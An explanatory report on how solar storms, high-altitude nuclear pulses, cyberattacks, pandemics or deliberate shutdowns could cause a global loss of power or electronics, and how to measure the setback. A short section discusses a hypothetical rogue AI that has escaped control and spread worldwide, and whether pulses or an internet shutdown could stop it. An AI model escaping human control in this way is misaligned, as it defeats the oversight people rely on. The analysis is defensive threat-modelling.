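# How far a global loss of electricity and electronics would set back modern society

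## What is a global electronics outage, and how is a setback measured?

A global electronics outage is a long, worldwide failure of electric power, electronic devices, or the supply of new chips. No such failure has ever happened. Countries have lost power for hours or days, wars and hurricanes have left regions without it for longer, and factories have run short of chips, but each time the rest of the world kept working and could send help. Researchers who study the global case therefore rely on these smaller events, engineering calculations and simulations. Their estimates of the damage range from a manageable economic loss to the end of city life.

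### Grids, chips and control systems

A grid is the connected system of power stations, lines, substations and controls that delivers electricity. It stores very little electricity, so generators must put in almost exactly as much power as customers take out at every moment. Operators judge this balance by the frequency of the current. Mains current alternates in direction, completing 50 full cycles a second (50 hertz) in Britain, and the large spinning generators on the grid turn in step with it. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. According to NESO's *What is frequency?*, a guide from the operator of Britain's system, the operator must routinely keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 and aims to keep it within 0.2.

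*Understanding the complexity of frequency and phase angle fluctuations in power grids* (2026) describes three layers of frequency correction, ordered by speed. Within seconds, contracted generators measure the frequency deviation and inject power in proportion to it (primary control). Over minutes, secondary control removes any remaining deviation. Over minutes to hours, operators may also reset each generator's target output and make sure they still have reserves (tertiary control). If all this fails, protective equipment disconnects plants and parts of the network to prevent damage. In continental Europe, this happens when the deviation exceeds 0.2 hertz, according to SMARD, the German energy regulator's data site. Disconnection can worsen the imbalance for everything still connected, so a local fault can grow into a blackout.

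Chips now do most of this work, much of which once relied on mechanical governors and telephone calls between control rooms. A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying a circuit of microscopic switches, often billions of them, that stores information, calculates, or controls another device. Most household appliances have chips for their display and controls, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, and when a chip fails the owner can often only replace it.

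In a power station or a waterworks, the chips sit inside an industrial control system, the computers and sensors that run the plant. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic loop in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor measures something physical, such as the pressure in a water main. A controller compares the reading with a target and calculates a correction, which an actuator (such as a valve, motor or breaker) carries out. The loop repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. People cannot always match that speed and regularity, which is one reason staff could not simply run the plant by hand.

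Because the grid needs electronics, it can fail without any fault in its electrical parts. In an example from NIST, a utility loses the microwave radio network that links its control centre to its equipment. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance spreads into a blackout over a wide area, which can stop refineries, pipelines and water treatment. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) describes a milder case, an "e-weakened" grid, in which every line and generator is sound but a failure in the information system forces operators to run the grid at lower performance, possibly by hand.

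Electronics also need the grid. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) reports a regression analysis of recovery after hurricanes, in which telecommunications relied on the return of power for 93% of their restoration, water systems for 89% and hospitals for 77%. These figures probably overstate the causal link somewhat, since blocked roads and missing crews delay all repairs at once. They also come from regional disasters, in which surrounding areas still functioned. Even so, the grid and electronics clearly depend on each other, which matters most when both are down, because engineers need communications to restart a grid and the communications need power.

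### Three cases

In a **power loss**, electricity stops but most devices would work again if it returned. A recent example is the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which traced the blackout to several interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting rapidly. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that both countries lost all of their national load in a cascade that took about 90 seconds. Portugal had power back after 12 hours and Spain after 16. Heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* adds that observers considered this recovery a masterstroke for an outage of that size. Phones and internet service failed widely during the blackout, but the phones themselves did not need rebuilding.

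In an **electronics loss**, devices and control equipment are themselves destroyed or unusable, so restoring power is not enough. The standard example is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of electric and magnetic fields from a nuclear explosion far above the ground. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes milder scenarios, in which people keep some machines running by using already extracted fuel, small local grids or shielded equipment, from a worst case in which every unshielded electronic device is lost.

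In a **chip-supply loss**, existing devices keep working, but nobody can make or deliver new chips. Carmakers faced a mild version of this in 2021, when they halted assembly lines because they lacked chips, while cars already on the road kept running.

The cases unfold at different speeds. People feel a power loss within hours, but repair crews still have working computers, radios and test equipment. After an electronics loss, the crews may have to replace their own tools first. A chip-supply loss has little effect on the first day and gets worse as equipment wears out. Combining the speed of one case with the permanence of another produces an estimate far worse than either.

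Most of the wild disagreement about severity looks like this kind of mixing. Consider some figures that all circulate as answers to the question of what happens when "the grid goes down":

- *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* models a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by the Sun so strong that it comes once in 10,000 years. About 1% of people in Europe and North America lose power for months to years, on the assumption that spare capacity in high-voltage transformers is 33% everywhere.
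- The insurance market Lloyd's put the world's losses from a hypothetical solar storm at $2.4 trillion over five years, as Allianz Commercial (2026) reports. That is well under 1% of what the world produces in five years.
- *Assessing the impact of catastrophic electricity loss on the food supply chain* finds that a HEMP over most of the continental United States could bring famine if recovery took a year.
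- BBC Science Focus' *What would happen if the internet suddenly stopped working?* imagines a billion deaths within a year.

These describe different events, so they do not contradict one another. The solar storm estimates concern power loss, and in the modelled storm nearly everyone keeps power or soon gets it back. The famine estimate assumes a pulse that can also wreck devices, with most of a continent affected and a year's delay. The last is a thought experiment that starts from the loss of the internet, which could fail while power and devices still worked.

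Estimates differ widely even for the same hazard. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, found estimates for geomagnetic storms that range from a big but manageable disruption to the destruction of 10–15% of the global economy. Researchers disagree about how much equipment such a storm would damage.

### Global catastrophic infrastructure loss

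Researchers call the extreme case global catastrophic infrastructure loss. Jehn and colleagues define it as the disruption of infrastructure and industrial production on a continental to global scale. They regard a prolonged failure of the electrical grid as the most likely route to it, because almost all industry runs on electricity. They list HEMP, geomagnetic storms, coordinated cyberattacks and pandemics deadly enough to keep workers at home as hypothetically possible causes. ALLFED, a charity that researches food supply after disasters, is more sceptical about geomagnetic storms. Its *How catastrophes impact access to food* says that storms like that of 1859, the strongest on the usual list, are unlikely to cause such a loss directly, though they could cause widespread temporary outages.

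Neither the definition nor ordinary usage sets a minimum duration. *Power Outage/ or Blackout*, from the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR), notes that the US Department of Homeland Security calls an interruption long-term after 72 hours, and that official definitions of a blackout's size are generally lacking. The Iberian blackout was short by that standard. The term "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" covers power loss and electronics loss if they are large and long enough. A loss of chip supply would not qualify at first, because infrastructure would keep running, but it could qualify later if control equipment failed faster than people could replace it.

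Losing industry also differs from collapse, which means the loss of large-scale government, trade and cities. Denkenberger and colleagues say a society could lose its industry without collapsing, and they think the loss of industry is unlikely to directly cause human extinction.

How badly a society fares depends on its resilience, which Jehn and colleagues divide into robustness, recovery and adaptation. Robustness is the ability to withstand the first shock and limit immediate harm. Recovery is the ability to restore essential functions soon enough to be useful. Adaptation is the ability to learn and reorganise while keeping core capabilities, even if the old structures have to change. For example, a country adapts when it replaces its dead electronic payment system with ration books instead of restoring it.

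Power engineers similarly graph performance over time as a curve that drops, stays low for a while and climbs back, which they call a resilience trapezoid. Engineers have not yet agreed on standard metrics for it, according to *Defining the Simulation Scope* (Jamieson et al., 2024).

### Measuring a setback

A setback can be measured by how far output falls, how long output takes to return to its old level, or how many years society ends up behind its former trend. People often quote the fall in output as though it were the number of years behind trend.

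Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year and an outage halves its output. At 3%, output doubles in 23.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.03), so the outage returns output to its level of 23.4 years earlier. Recovery could take more or less time than this, depending on growth after the outage. Output would regain its previous level in 5 years if growth averaged 14.9% a year, or in 100 years if it averaged 0.7%.

Suppose output returns to its old level after 8 years and growth resumes at 3% a year. From then on, society is 8 years behind, producing each year what it would otherwise have produced 8 years earlier. Its output is 1 ÷ 1.03⁸ of the trend, or about 79%, a gap of 21%. That gap is the growth missed during the 8 years. It measures the same setback as the 8-year delay, so it should not be added as a further loss.

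The table repeats this calculation for other recovery times. In each case, output is assumed to halve at first and to grow at 3% once it has returned to its old level.

| Years until old level returns | Average yearly growth needed | Years behind trend afterwards | Output as share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.9% | 5 | 86% |
| 8 | 9.1% | 8 | 79% |
| 23.4 | 3.0% | 23.4 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 100 | 5% |

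The last two columns don't show how far output falls. An economy that loses a fifth of its output and one that loses four fifths count as equally far behind if both take 8 years to regain the old level, although life in the meantime would be very different between the two.

The lag doesn't have to be permanent. If the economy grew at 5% after year 8 instead of 3%, it would rejoin the old trend a little over 12 years later, about 20 years after the outage. We need historical evidence to tell whether real economies catch up like this.

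All three measures track total output and don't count deaths. If many people die, output per survivor can look healthy even though the society has suffered terribly. The measures also don't show which goods are missing, so an economy at half its former size might or might not feed everyone. Jehn and colleagues allow for this by judging resilience against either the level before the event or the minimum that people need to survive.

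### Why "back to the 1970s" misleads

Claims about the loss of electronics often express the setback as a date. The BBC Science Focus thought experiment, for example, ends with the global economy at "1930s levels". That could be correct for the economy's total size, but output per person would be less than a third of what it was in the 1930s. The world then had little more than two billion people, and today's would still have over seven billion after a billion deaths.

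Another problem with the 1970s version is that an office in 1970 had typists, filing rooms, clerks who knew the files, and telephone operators, and an office that lost its computers today would not get them back. ITU's *When digital systems fail* (2026), which the UN telecommunications agency produced with UNDRR and the university Sciences Po, finds that analogue skills and fallback options across sectors have disappeared or are no longer tested. In its solar storm scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, hospital staff who have only ever used electronic records cannot find patient information, and bank branches without cash reserves cannot serve customers. The report also gives a real example from aviation, where satellite navigation has displaced older piloting skills so thoroughly that special training programmes now exist to preserve them.

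Backup systems matter as much as skill. After Russian attacks disrupted the digital parts of Ukraine's grid, its operators could go back to manual control. Jehn and colleagues expect this to be harder in more modern grids, which are less likely to have a manual mode. In *What Happens When the Machines Stop?*, Herwix, Tieman and colleagues (2023) simulated food supply and similarly found that the more digitised a society was, the worse its food system coped with an extreme blackout.

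The comparison with 1970 can also overstate the setback. People who lose their computers still have today's roads, buildings and medical knowledge. If they lose only power, they still have the computers too, and need only electricity to use them.

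## What could disable grids or electronics across the world?

The cause of an outage would determine whether people lost only their power or their devices too. The causes also differ in reach. A solar storm disturbs the magnetic field of the whole planet, whereas the fast pulse from a nuclear explosion in space reaches only places within line of sight of the explosion. Researchers can estimate how often solar storms occur because observers have measured the Earth's magnetic field for nearly two centuries. They have almost no past cases from which to estimate the frequency of attacks and pandemics large enough to stop the world's grids.

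### Geomagnetic storms

A geomagnetic storm starts when the Sun throws off a cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection, and the cloud strikes the Earth's magnetic field. The fastest clouds arrive in well under a day. The strike makes the magnetic field at ground level fluctuate, which produces an electric field and so a voltage along long conductors such as power lines, pipelines and railways.

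The voltage depends on the rock below as well as on the storm. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in Virginia, where the hard rock of the Appalachians conducts poorly and strengthens the electric field, while the sediments of the coastal plain conduct well and weaken it. In a survey of the north-eastern United States, the sites with the highest and lowest expected fields were both in Virginia.

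The weak point of the grid is the transformer, which has two coils of wire around an iron core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetises the core one way and then the other, 50 or 60 times a second, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the second coil. Storm currents change far more slowly, taking from ten seconds to a few hours over each cycle, so they act almost like direct current in a transformer. They flow in and out through its earth connection and magnetise the core steadily in one direction. During one half of every normal cycle, this adds to the usual magnetism and the core reaches the limit of what it can carry, which engineers call half-cycle saturation.

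A saturated transformer core no longer confines its magnetic field. The field leaks into the windings and steel parts and heats them, which ages the insulation or ruins the transformer. The transformer also distorts the current, which can cause protective equipment to disconnect healthy parts of the grid. It draws much more reactive power, which flows back and forth to maintain magnetic fields without doing useful work. If many transformers do this at once, voltage can collapse across a whole region.

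A geomagnetic storm can cause a much longer outage by overheating transformers than by collapsing a grid's voltage. A quick collapse may leave the transformers undamaged. In March 1989, a storm brought down Hydro-Québec's grid in about ninety seconds, and over six million people lost power for about nine hours. If a storm destroyed many large transformers, the outage could last months because replacements are slow to build.

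The best-known solar storm, the Carrington event of September 1859, happened before power grids existed. It disrupted telegraphs around the world, and operators reported sparks from their equipment. Denkenberger and colleagues note that people saw the northern lights in Cuba and Jamaica.

#### How often does an 1859-sized storm come?

Researchers usually rank storms by the Dst index, which measures how much Earth's magnetic field weakens at low latitudes, in nanotesla (nT). More negative values mean stronger storms. The 1989 storm reached −589 nT. Data for the 1859 storm are patchy, and *Extreme solar events* (Cliver and colleagues, 2022) found published values from −625 to −1,760 nT. A recent reconstruction from the records of the Colaba observatory in Bombay gives about −949 nT. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) concludes that the storms of February 1872 and May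 1921 were of comparable strength.

Cliver and colleagues also collected estimates of the average time between storms of at least −850 nT. The estimates range from 49 to 333 years, with a median of 93. If storms occur at random, once every T years on average, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − e^(−10/T). The table applies this formula to some of the estimates.

| How the estimate was made | Average wait (years) | Chance per decade |
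|---|---|---|
| Power law, data from 1957 to 2016 | 49 | 18% |
| Lognormal, maximum likelihood | 88 | 11% |
| Power law, data from 1964 to 2016 | 97 | 10% |
| Lognormal, weighted least squares | 278 | 4% |
| Lognormal, compared with the power laws above | 333 | 3% |

The power law and the lognormal are two mathematical curves that describe how quickly storms become rarer as they get stronger. Both can fit the ordinary storms in the record but give different estimates for extreme ones, because the power law falls off more slowly. The results also depend on which years are included. Dropping the first seven years of the record raised one estimate from 49 years to 97.

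*Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues, 2012) estimates a much longer wait of about 500 years. But it assumes that the 1859 storm reached −1,760 nT, nearly twice the recent figure, and extrapolates from only 25 years of data.

A cruder method is to count storms. Three of roughly this size in the 167 years since 1859 would mean one every 56 years, but that count is biased because it begins with one of the storms. Leaving out the 1859 storm gives two, or one every 84 years, which is close to the median estimate. A chance of around 10% per decade therefore seems reasonable, though two storms are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

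A storm much stronger than the one in 1859 may be possible. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) uses storms from 1957 to 2014 to argue for an upper limit of about −851 nT, which would make the 1859 storm roughly the worst case. This limit looks too low, because the best current values for 1859 and 1921 both exceed it. In July 2012 a fast cloud left the far side of the Sun and missed the Earth. One model found that it could have caused a storm of −1,182 nT if it had hit under the conditions most favourable to a strong storm. Theoretical limits, based on how much stress the Earth's magnetic field can withstand, are around −2,000 to −2,500 nT.

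#### Do tree rings record far larger storms?

Trees and polar ice preserve traces of much more violent solar activity. When energetic particles from the Sun hit the atmosphere, they create radioactive carbon, which trees absorb. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (2026) reports that extreme particle events happen roughly once every 1,500 years, at irregular intervals. The first one researchers identified dates from AD 774. The strongest known event, in 12350 BC, was 18% stronger than that one.

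Denkenberger and colleagues refer to two solar storms in the past 2,000 years that were much stronger than the one in 1859, and treat a global loss of electricity from such a storm as possible. But geomagnetic storms and bursts of solar particles can occur separately. *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints* (2026) found no significant increase in radioactive chlorine or beryllium in ice from Greenland and Antarctica dating to 1859. Any particle burst that year must therefore have been at least about ten times weaker than the one in 774, even though the geomagnetic storm was one of the strongest on record. The paper also found that only about 32% of the largest geomagnetic storms of the Space Age came with a particle burst detectable at ground level.

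The ancient spikes show that the Sun can produce far more energetic outbursts than any that modern instruments have recorded, but not how strong the accompanying magnetic storms were, or whether there were any.

#### How much of the world would go dark?

An extreme geomagnetic storm would affect places that ordinary storms do not. *GIC--Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) cites simulations in which the electric fields are more than twice as strong as in 1989 and the danger zone shifts towards the equator, into the southern United States and central and southern Europe. Even the weaker storm of May 2024 caused peaks in induced current in Latin America and New Zealand, according to *Empirical Relationship for Geomagnetically Induced Currents (GIC) and Solar Wind Conditions* (2026).

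A solar storm can affect a wide area without shutting down every grid in it. Verma and colleagues cite a model in which a once-in-250-years storm cuts power to about 5.1 million people in the United States, or 1.5% of the population. An earlier version, *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024), put the figure at 5.7 million for that storm and just over four million for a once-in-100-years storm. These models count only transformers that overheat and leave out voltage collapse, which caused the Québec blackout, so they probably understate how many people would lose power for a few hours. They are more useful for estimating how many people would still lack power weeks later.

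Older and more alarming figures were often based on an assumed blackout size. In a set of scenarios from 2017, for example, the modellers chose the share of Americans who would lose power, which ranged from 8% to 66%. *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (2021) similarly criticises two prominent worst cases because the ages and characteristics of the transformers were essentially assumed. In one of those cases, 20–40 million people were affected.

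A storm's Dst value also does not translate directly into damage. Cliver and colleagues describe measurements on a Finnish gas pipeline in 2003. The largest current, 57 amperes, came when the index was barely at the level of an intense storm, while a far stronger storm three weeks later produced less than 24 amperes. A 10% chance per decade of a storm like the one in 1859 therefore does not imply a 10% chance of a global blackout. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that such a storm could disable electrical systems at high latitudes, which might represent a tenth of the world's electricity and industry. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, by contrast, estimates that only about 1% of people in Europe and North America would lose power for long, even in a once-in-10,000-years storm.

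A geomagnetic storm can destroy transformers and cut off power, but most electronics would survive because they are too small for the storm to induce a damaging voltage in them. If the storm produced a field of 10 volts per kilometre, the voltage would add up to 2,000 volts over a 200-kilometre power line, but only 0.0015 volts over a 15-centimetre phone, about a thousandth of what a small battery supplies.

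### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space causes no blast damage on the ground, but its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air in the upper atmosphere. These electrons curve in the Earth's magnetic field and give off an intense pulse of radio energy. This pulse, called E1, is the first of three parts of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), and the two that follow are slower. The figures below come mainly from *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit whose members account for 90% of US electric utility revenue.

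| Part | Timing | Peak field at the ground | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Rises in 2.5 billionths of a second | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Electronics, directly or through attached cables |
| E2 | A millionth to a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per metre | Resembles nearby lightning; EPRI expects no damage to the transmission system |
| E3 | One second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Transformers, in the same way as a solar storm |

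The peak field of E1 is five million times stronger than the storm field of 10 volts per kilometre in the phone example, so E1 can harm devices that a solar storm would not. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, notes that the peak field would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. That could destroy small components connected to it. Devices on long cables are in more danger because the cable collects more energy.

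But many devices would be exposed to much less than the peak field. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, and concrete and masonry also weaken it. Modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity, which also helps against E1, though how much is unpredictable. Vermeer considers the total damage highly uncertain even where the field is strongest, and sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse.

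A few nuclear tests have produced electromagnetic pulses that affected equipment on the ground. In July 1962, the United States exploded a weapon some 900 miles from Hawaii in a test called Starfish Prime. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* recounts that it knocked out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms. Hawaii kept most of its power. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan in 1961 and 1962 reportedly damaged communications, power supplies and safety devices. These tests prove that a pulse can disrupt equipment far away, but they don't show how today's equipment would fare, because hardly anything contained a chip in 1962.

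#### The EMP Commission and EPRI

The gravest warnings have come from the EMP Commission, a panel of experts that the US Congress established in 2001. Its *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) warned that one attack might shut down a large part of the grid in the exposed area almost instantly, and that the failure could spread to grids beyond it. Its *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2018) said that a nationwide blackout could plausibly last a year or longer, and that a large fraction of Americans could die from starvation, disease and the collapse of society.

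The most famous estimate, from Pry's statement to Congress, *The EMP Threat* (2015), is that a pulse or a solar superstorm could kill up to nine in ten Americans. For solar storms, this is very hard to reconcile with the models above, in which almost everyone keeps power or soon gets it back. Whether a nuclear pulse could kill that many depends on how much equipment would break and how long repairs would take.

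EPRI spent three years on the first of these questions, with support from more than 60 US utilities, and published its findings in April 2019. It concluded that E3 could black out several states through voltage collapse. It did not expect E3 to cause widespread damage to large transformers, because the pulse is too short to heat most of them to failure. It was more concerned that E1 would damage substation electronics, particularly the digital protective relays, which detect faults and trigger circuit breakers to open.

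*EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) summarises EPRI's laboratory tests on relays, which had mixed results. The relays withstood direct exposure to the pulse's field better than expected, but they failed at lower voltages than expected when engineers injected the pulse through the wires, mimicking how a real pulse would arrive through cables. Simulations also showed that cables would pick up higher voltages than expected. A control building with metal on all six sides was enough to protect the relays.

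The two sides disagree partly about the size of the pulse. EPRI's final analysis used an E3 field of 35 volts per kilometre, a figure supplied by Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Commission, working from measurements of two Soviet tests in 1962, recommended that industry prepare for 85 volts per kilometre. On a 200-kilometre line, the lower field would produce 7,000 volts and the higher one 17,000. Critics from a military-led task force objected in *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (OTH Journal, 2019) that EPRI had set the field too low and had assumed a single weapon, when an attacker might use several.

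Much of the remaining disagreement comes from an easily missed condition in EPRI's conclusion. EPRI expected recovery to resemble that from other large blackouts if utilities had already protected their substations against E1, but found that E1 damage could otherwise seriously hamper recovery. Utilities had barely begun this work by November 2020, when those in EPRI's pilot programme were working on 19 substations and only one project was complete.

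EPRI had also studied only the high-voltage transmission system. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton warned readers not to conclude "that EPRI has solved the HEMP problem", since a pulse "would hit everything". EPRI's preliminary work on the local networks that deliver power to homes and businesses has since found that E1 could cause widespread damage to electronics and insulation there.

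The evidence so far suggests that a single high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would cut power across several states and disable some electronics, though how many is unknown. Research by the Electric Power Research Institute suggests that the pulse is unlikely to burn out transformers across the continent, but it gives much less reason to think that the millions of smaller devices operators would need to restart the grid would survive.

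#### Why one explosion is not enough

A weapon that explodes 200 kilometres up can affect a circle of about three million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States, according to EPRI, but the field is far weaker over most of that circle. The common claim that one bomb could send a whole country back to the pre-electric age comes from the size of the full circle. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion produces more than three quarters of the peak field over about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take some 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. By the same arithmetic, covering all of the world's land would take 1,500. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the air, which weakens the next pulse until the air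 recovers.

An attacker who accepted a weaker field or chose targets carefully would need fewer weapons. But a worldwide loss of electronics would still require something like a general nuclear war, in which other weapons would presumably be destroying cities at the same time. Nobody has a frequency estimate for such an event comparable to those for solar storms. The EMP Commission judged in 2017 that Russia, China and North Korea could carry out an EMP attack on the United States, but their ability to do so is weak evidence of how likely they are to try.

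### Cyberattacks and faulty software

A cyberattack can cause a blackout without damaging any heavy equipment. In December 2015, attackers who had been inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for months took control of the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also corrupted the software in devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours, but normal remote control took months to return.

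The attack thus caused both a power cut and a small loss of electronics. The power cut was short because the breakers still had manual controls and the staff knew how to work them. The electronics loss lasted longer because the corrupted devices were useless, though physically intact. Attacks can also break machinery. Denkenberger and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

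More recent attacks have not come close to causing a national blackout. In December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They cut the grid operator's contact with the farms and damaged control devices there, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers targeted many small sites instead of one control room. As more electricity comes from such sites, an attacker who finds a weakness in a common device can use it in more places.

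The widest computer failure so far happened by accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some emergency call centres went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not start up far enough to receive a correction. In many cases someone had to go to the machine and delete the bad file. Most organisations recovered within days, with the help of power, phones and unaffected computers.

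Fewer than 1% of Windows computers failed, and grids stayed up. Yet this small mistake reached more countries in an hour than any known cyberattack on a power system, because organisations everywhere had installed the same program and let it update itself. Grids are harder to hit all at once. Utilities use different equipment in different arrangements and often keep their control systems separate from office computers, so an attacker usually has to study each one. The attack on Ukraine's grid took months to prepare and targeted only three companies.

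If AI systems can study a network and tailor an attack to it, an attacker could prepare attacks on many grids at once without employing many experts. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses, so the net effect is unclear. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a different danger, closer to the CrowdStrike case. If essential institutions come to depend on the same AI models or computing infrastructure, places that used to fail separately may fail together. They give no probability for this.

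*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can expose gaps in planning, but it starts with a successful attack, so it isn't evidence of how likely one is.

The EMP Commission cited US Cyber Command's view that Russia and China could black out much of the American grid for extended periods. It also said an attacker might combine cyberattacks with sabotage and a nuclear pulse. Physical sabotage needs little technology. In 2013, snipers disabled 17 transformers at a substation in California, and repairs took about a month. A former head of the US energy regulator has claimed that attacks on fewer than a dozen key substations could cause long and widespread blackouts. But to cause such blackouts on every continent, an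 attacker would need people near hundreds of sites, all striking before anyone increased security.

### Pandemics

A pandemic could shut down equipment without damaging it if too few people came to work to keep it running. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how this could happen.

As infections rise, utilities lose staff to illness, fear, quarantine and death. The grid keeps running for some weeks, but storms and ordinary faults go on damaging it, and the remaining crews cannot repair everything quickly, so small blackouts follow. Eventually the gap between supply and demand grows so large that power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and there are not enough staff to restart them. The large blackout then stops phones, the internet, water supply, and oil and gas extraction. Without fuel and communications, suppliers can no longer deliver the spare parts needed to repair the grid, which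 prolongs the outage.

Some of these links act within a day and others over months. The first small blackouts in a pandemic would therefore serve as a warning, which is an advantage over a storm or an attack. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that governments could use this warning to tell people to store water. They also mention that soldiers could fill vacant posts, though untrained soldiers can guard a power station more easily than run one.

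Covid-19 tested the early steps of this chain. Some grid operators housed control-room staff on site to protect them from infection, and grids kept working. A pandemic would have to be much deadlier, or frighten essential workers much more, to cause a large blackout. Denkenberger and colleagues add that if a disease were lethal enough, it might be rational for people to abandon crowded industrial workplaces to save lives.

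Their account is a qualitative scenario, with no estimate of how many workers a grid can lose before it fails. That number surely differs between a control room with a few dozen specialists and a large pool of line workers. A grid failure would be a power loss, but a severe pandemic could cause a chip-supply loss sooner, since chipmaking relies on imports from many places and countries might ban trade for fear of infection.

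### Deliberate shutdown

A government might also cause an outage on purpose. Vermeer examined whether the United States could use nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown as a last resort against an AI system that had escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity.

He found pulses an unattractive option. Covering enough of the world could take more than a hundred explosions, as described above, and the main targets, large computing centres, are often in buildings that weaken the pulse. Other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate. People would also lose the power, communications and computers they needed to deal with what remained of the AI. If the AI had protected robots or backups, the pulse might hurt humanity more than it hurt the AI.

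A complete shutdown of the internet may not be possible. Vermeer considered interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. Interfering with those systems would require control over many organisations, a good number of them outside the United States, and network operators keep copies of address records that would keep most traffic moving for about a day. Physically disconnecting everything would be hard because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 submarine cables, active or planned, as well as satellites and private links. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling a small share of these could disrupt most of it, but some routes would remain.

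Even a partial shutdown of the internet would do great harm, since industrial control systems, finance and public safety all use it. Power stations and devices would remain intact, so the harm would depend on how well they could work without the internet. In principle, engineers could reverse the shutdown by reconnecting what they had disconnected. Vermeer concludes that none of the tools he examined is likely to be reliable. A deliberate global outage is therefore a remote possibility, which a government would consider only if the situation were already catastrophic.

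### Which causes could be global?

| Cause | Main case | Likely reach | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1859-sized solar storm | Power loss | Disturbance worldwide, long outages in scattered regions | About 10% per decade for the storm, much less for a global blackout |
| One high-altitude nuclear explosion | Power loss with some electronics loss | Several US states, perhaps more | No usable estimate |
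| Many such explosions | Electronics loss | Several continents | Probably only in a general nuclear war |
| Cyberattack on grids | Power loss | One country or region | Small attacks recur; no estimate for a global one |
| Faulty or compromised common software | Devices unusable until repaired | Worldwide among its users | Happened in 2024 on a limited scale |
| Extreme pandemic | Power loss, possibly chip-supply loss | Worldwide | No estimate of grid failure |
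| Deliberate internet shutdown | Devices and power intact but disconnected | Worldwide but incomplete | Remote |

A solar storm is the only cause considered here that could affect the whole planet and is fairly likely within a lifetime, but its outages would probably be regional, and unaffected countries could send help. Single nuclear explosions, sabotage and cyberattacks of the kind seen so far also have regional effects. An extreme pandemic, or an attack on or error in software that many grids share, could more plausibly cut power on every continent, though most hardware would survive. Destroying electronics across the world would be harder still, and of the causes considered here, only a nuclear war with many high-altitude explosions could plausibly do it.

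## What stops working, and in what order, when the power stays off?

When the grid fails, each service works until its backup, such as a battery, water tank or diesel generator, runs out. Engineers usually size these backups for short, local outages, so a long, widespread outage uses them up in a fairly predictable order.

The most detailed account of the order in which things stop working comes from the German parliament's technology assessment office. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010), in *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, examined a hypothetical power cut of at least two weeks across several German states. They worked from expert reports and past outages, so their timings are informed judgements, and some are out of date. For example, about half of German landlines were still analogue in 2010, and a simple analogue phone drew its power from the telephone line. Nearly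 all lines now use internet telephony, which needs a powered router in the home.

The table shows how long backups usually last. Most of the figures are German and date from around 2010, but those for data centres and nuclear plants reflect common practice, mainly in the United States.

| Service | Backup | Usual life |
|---|---|---|
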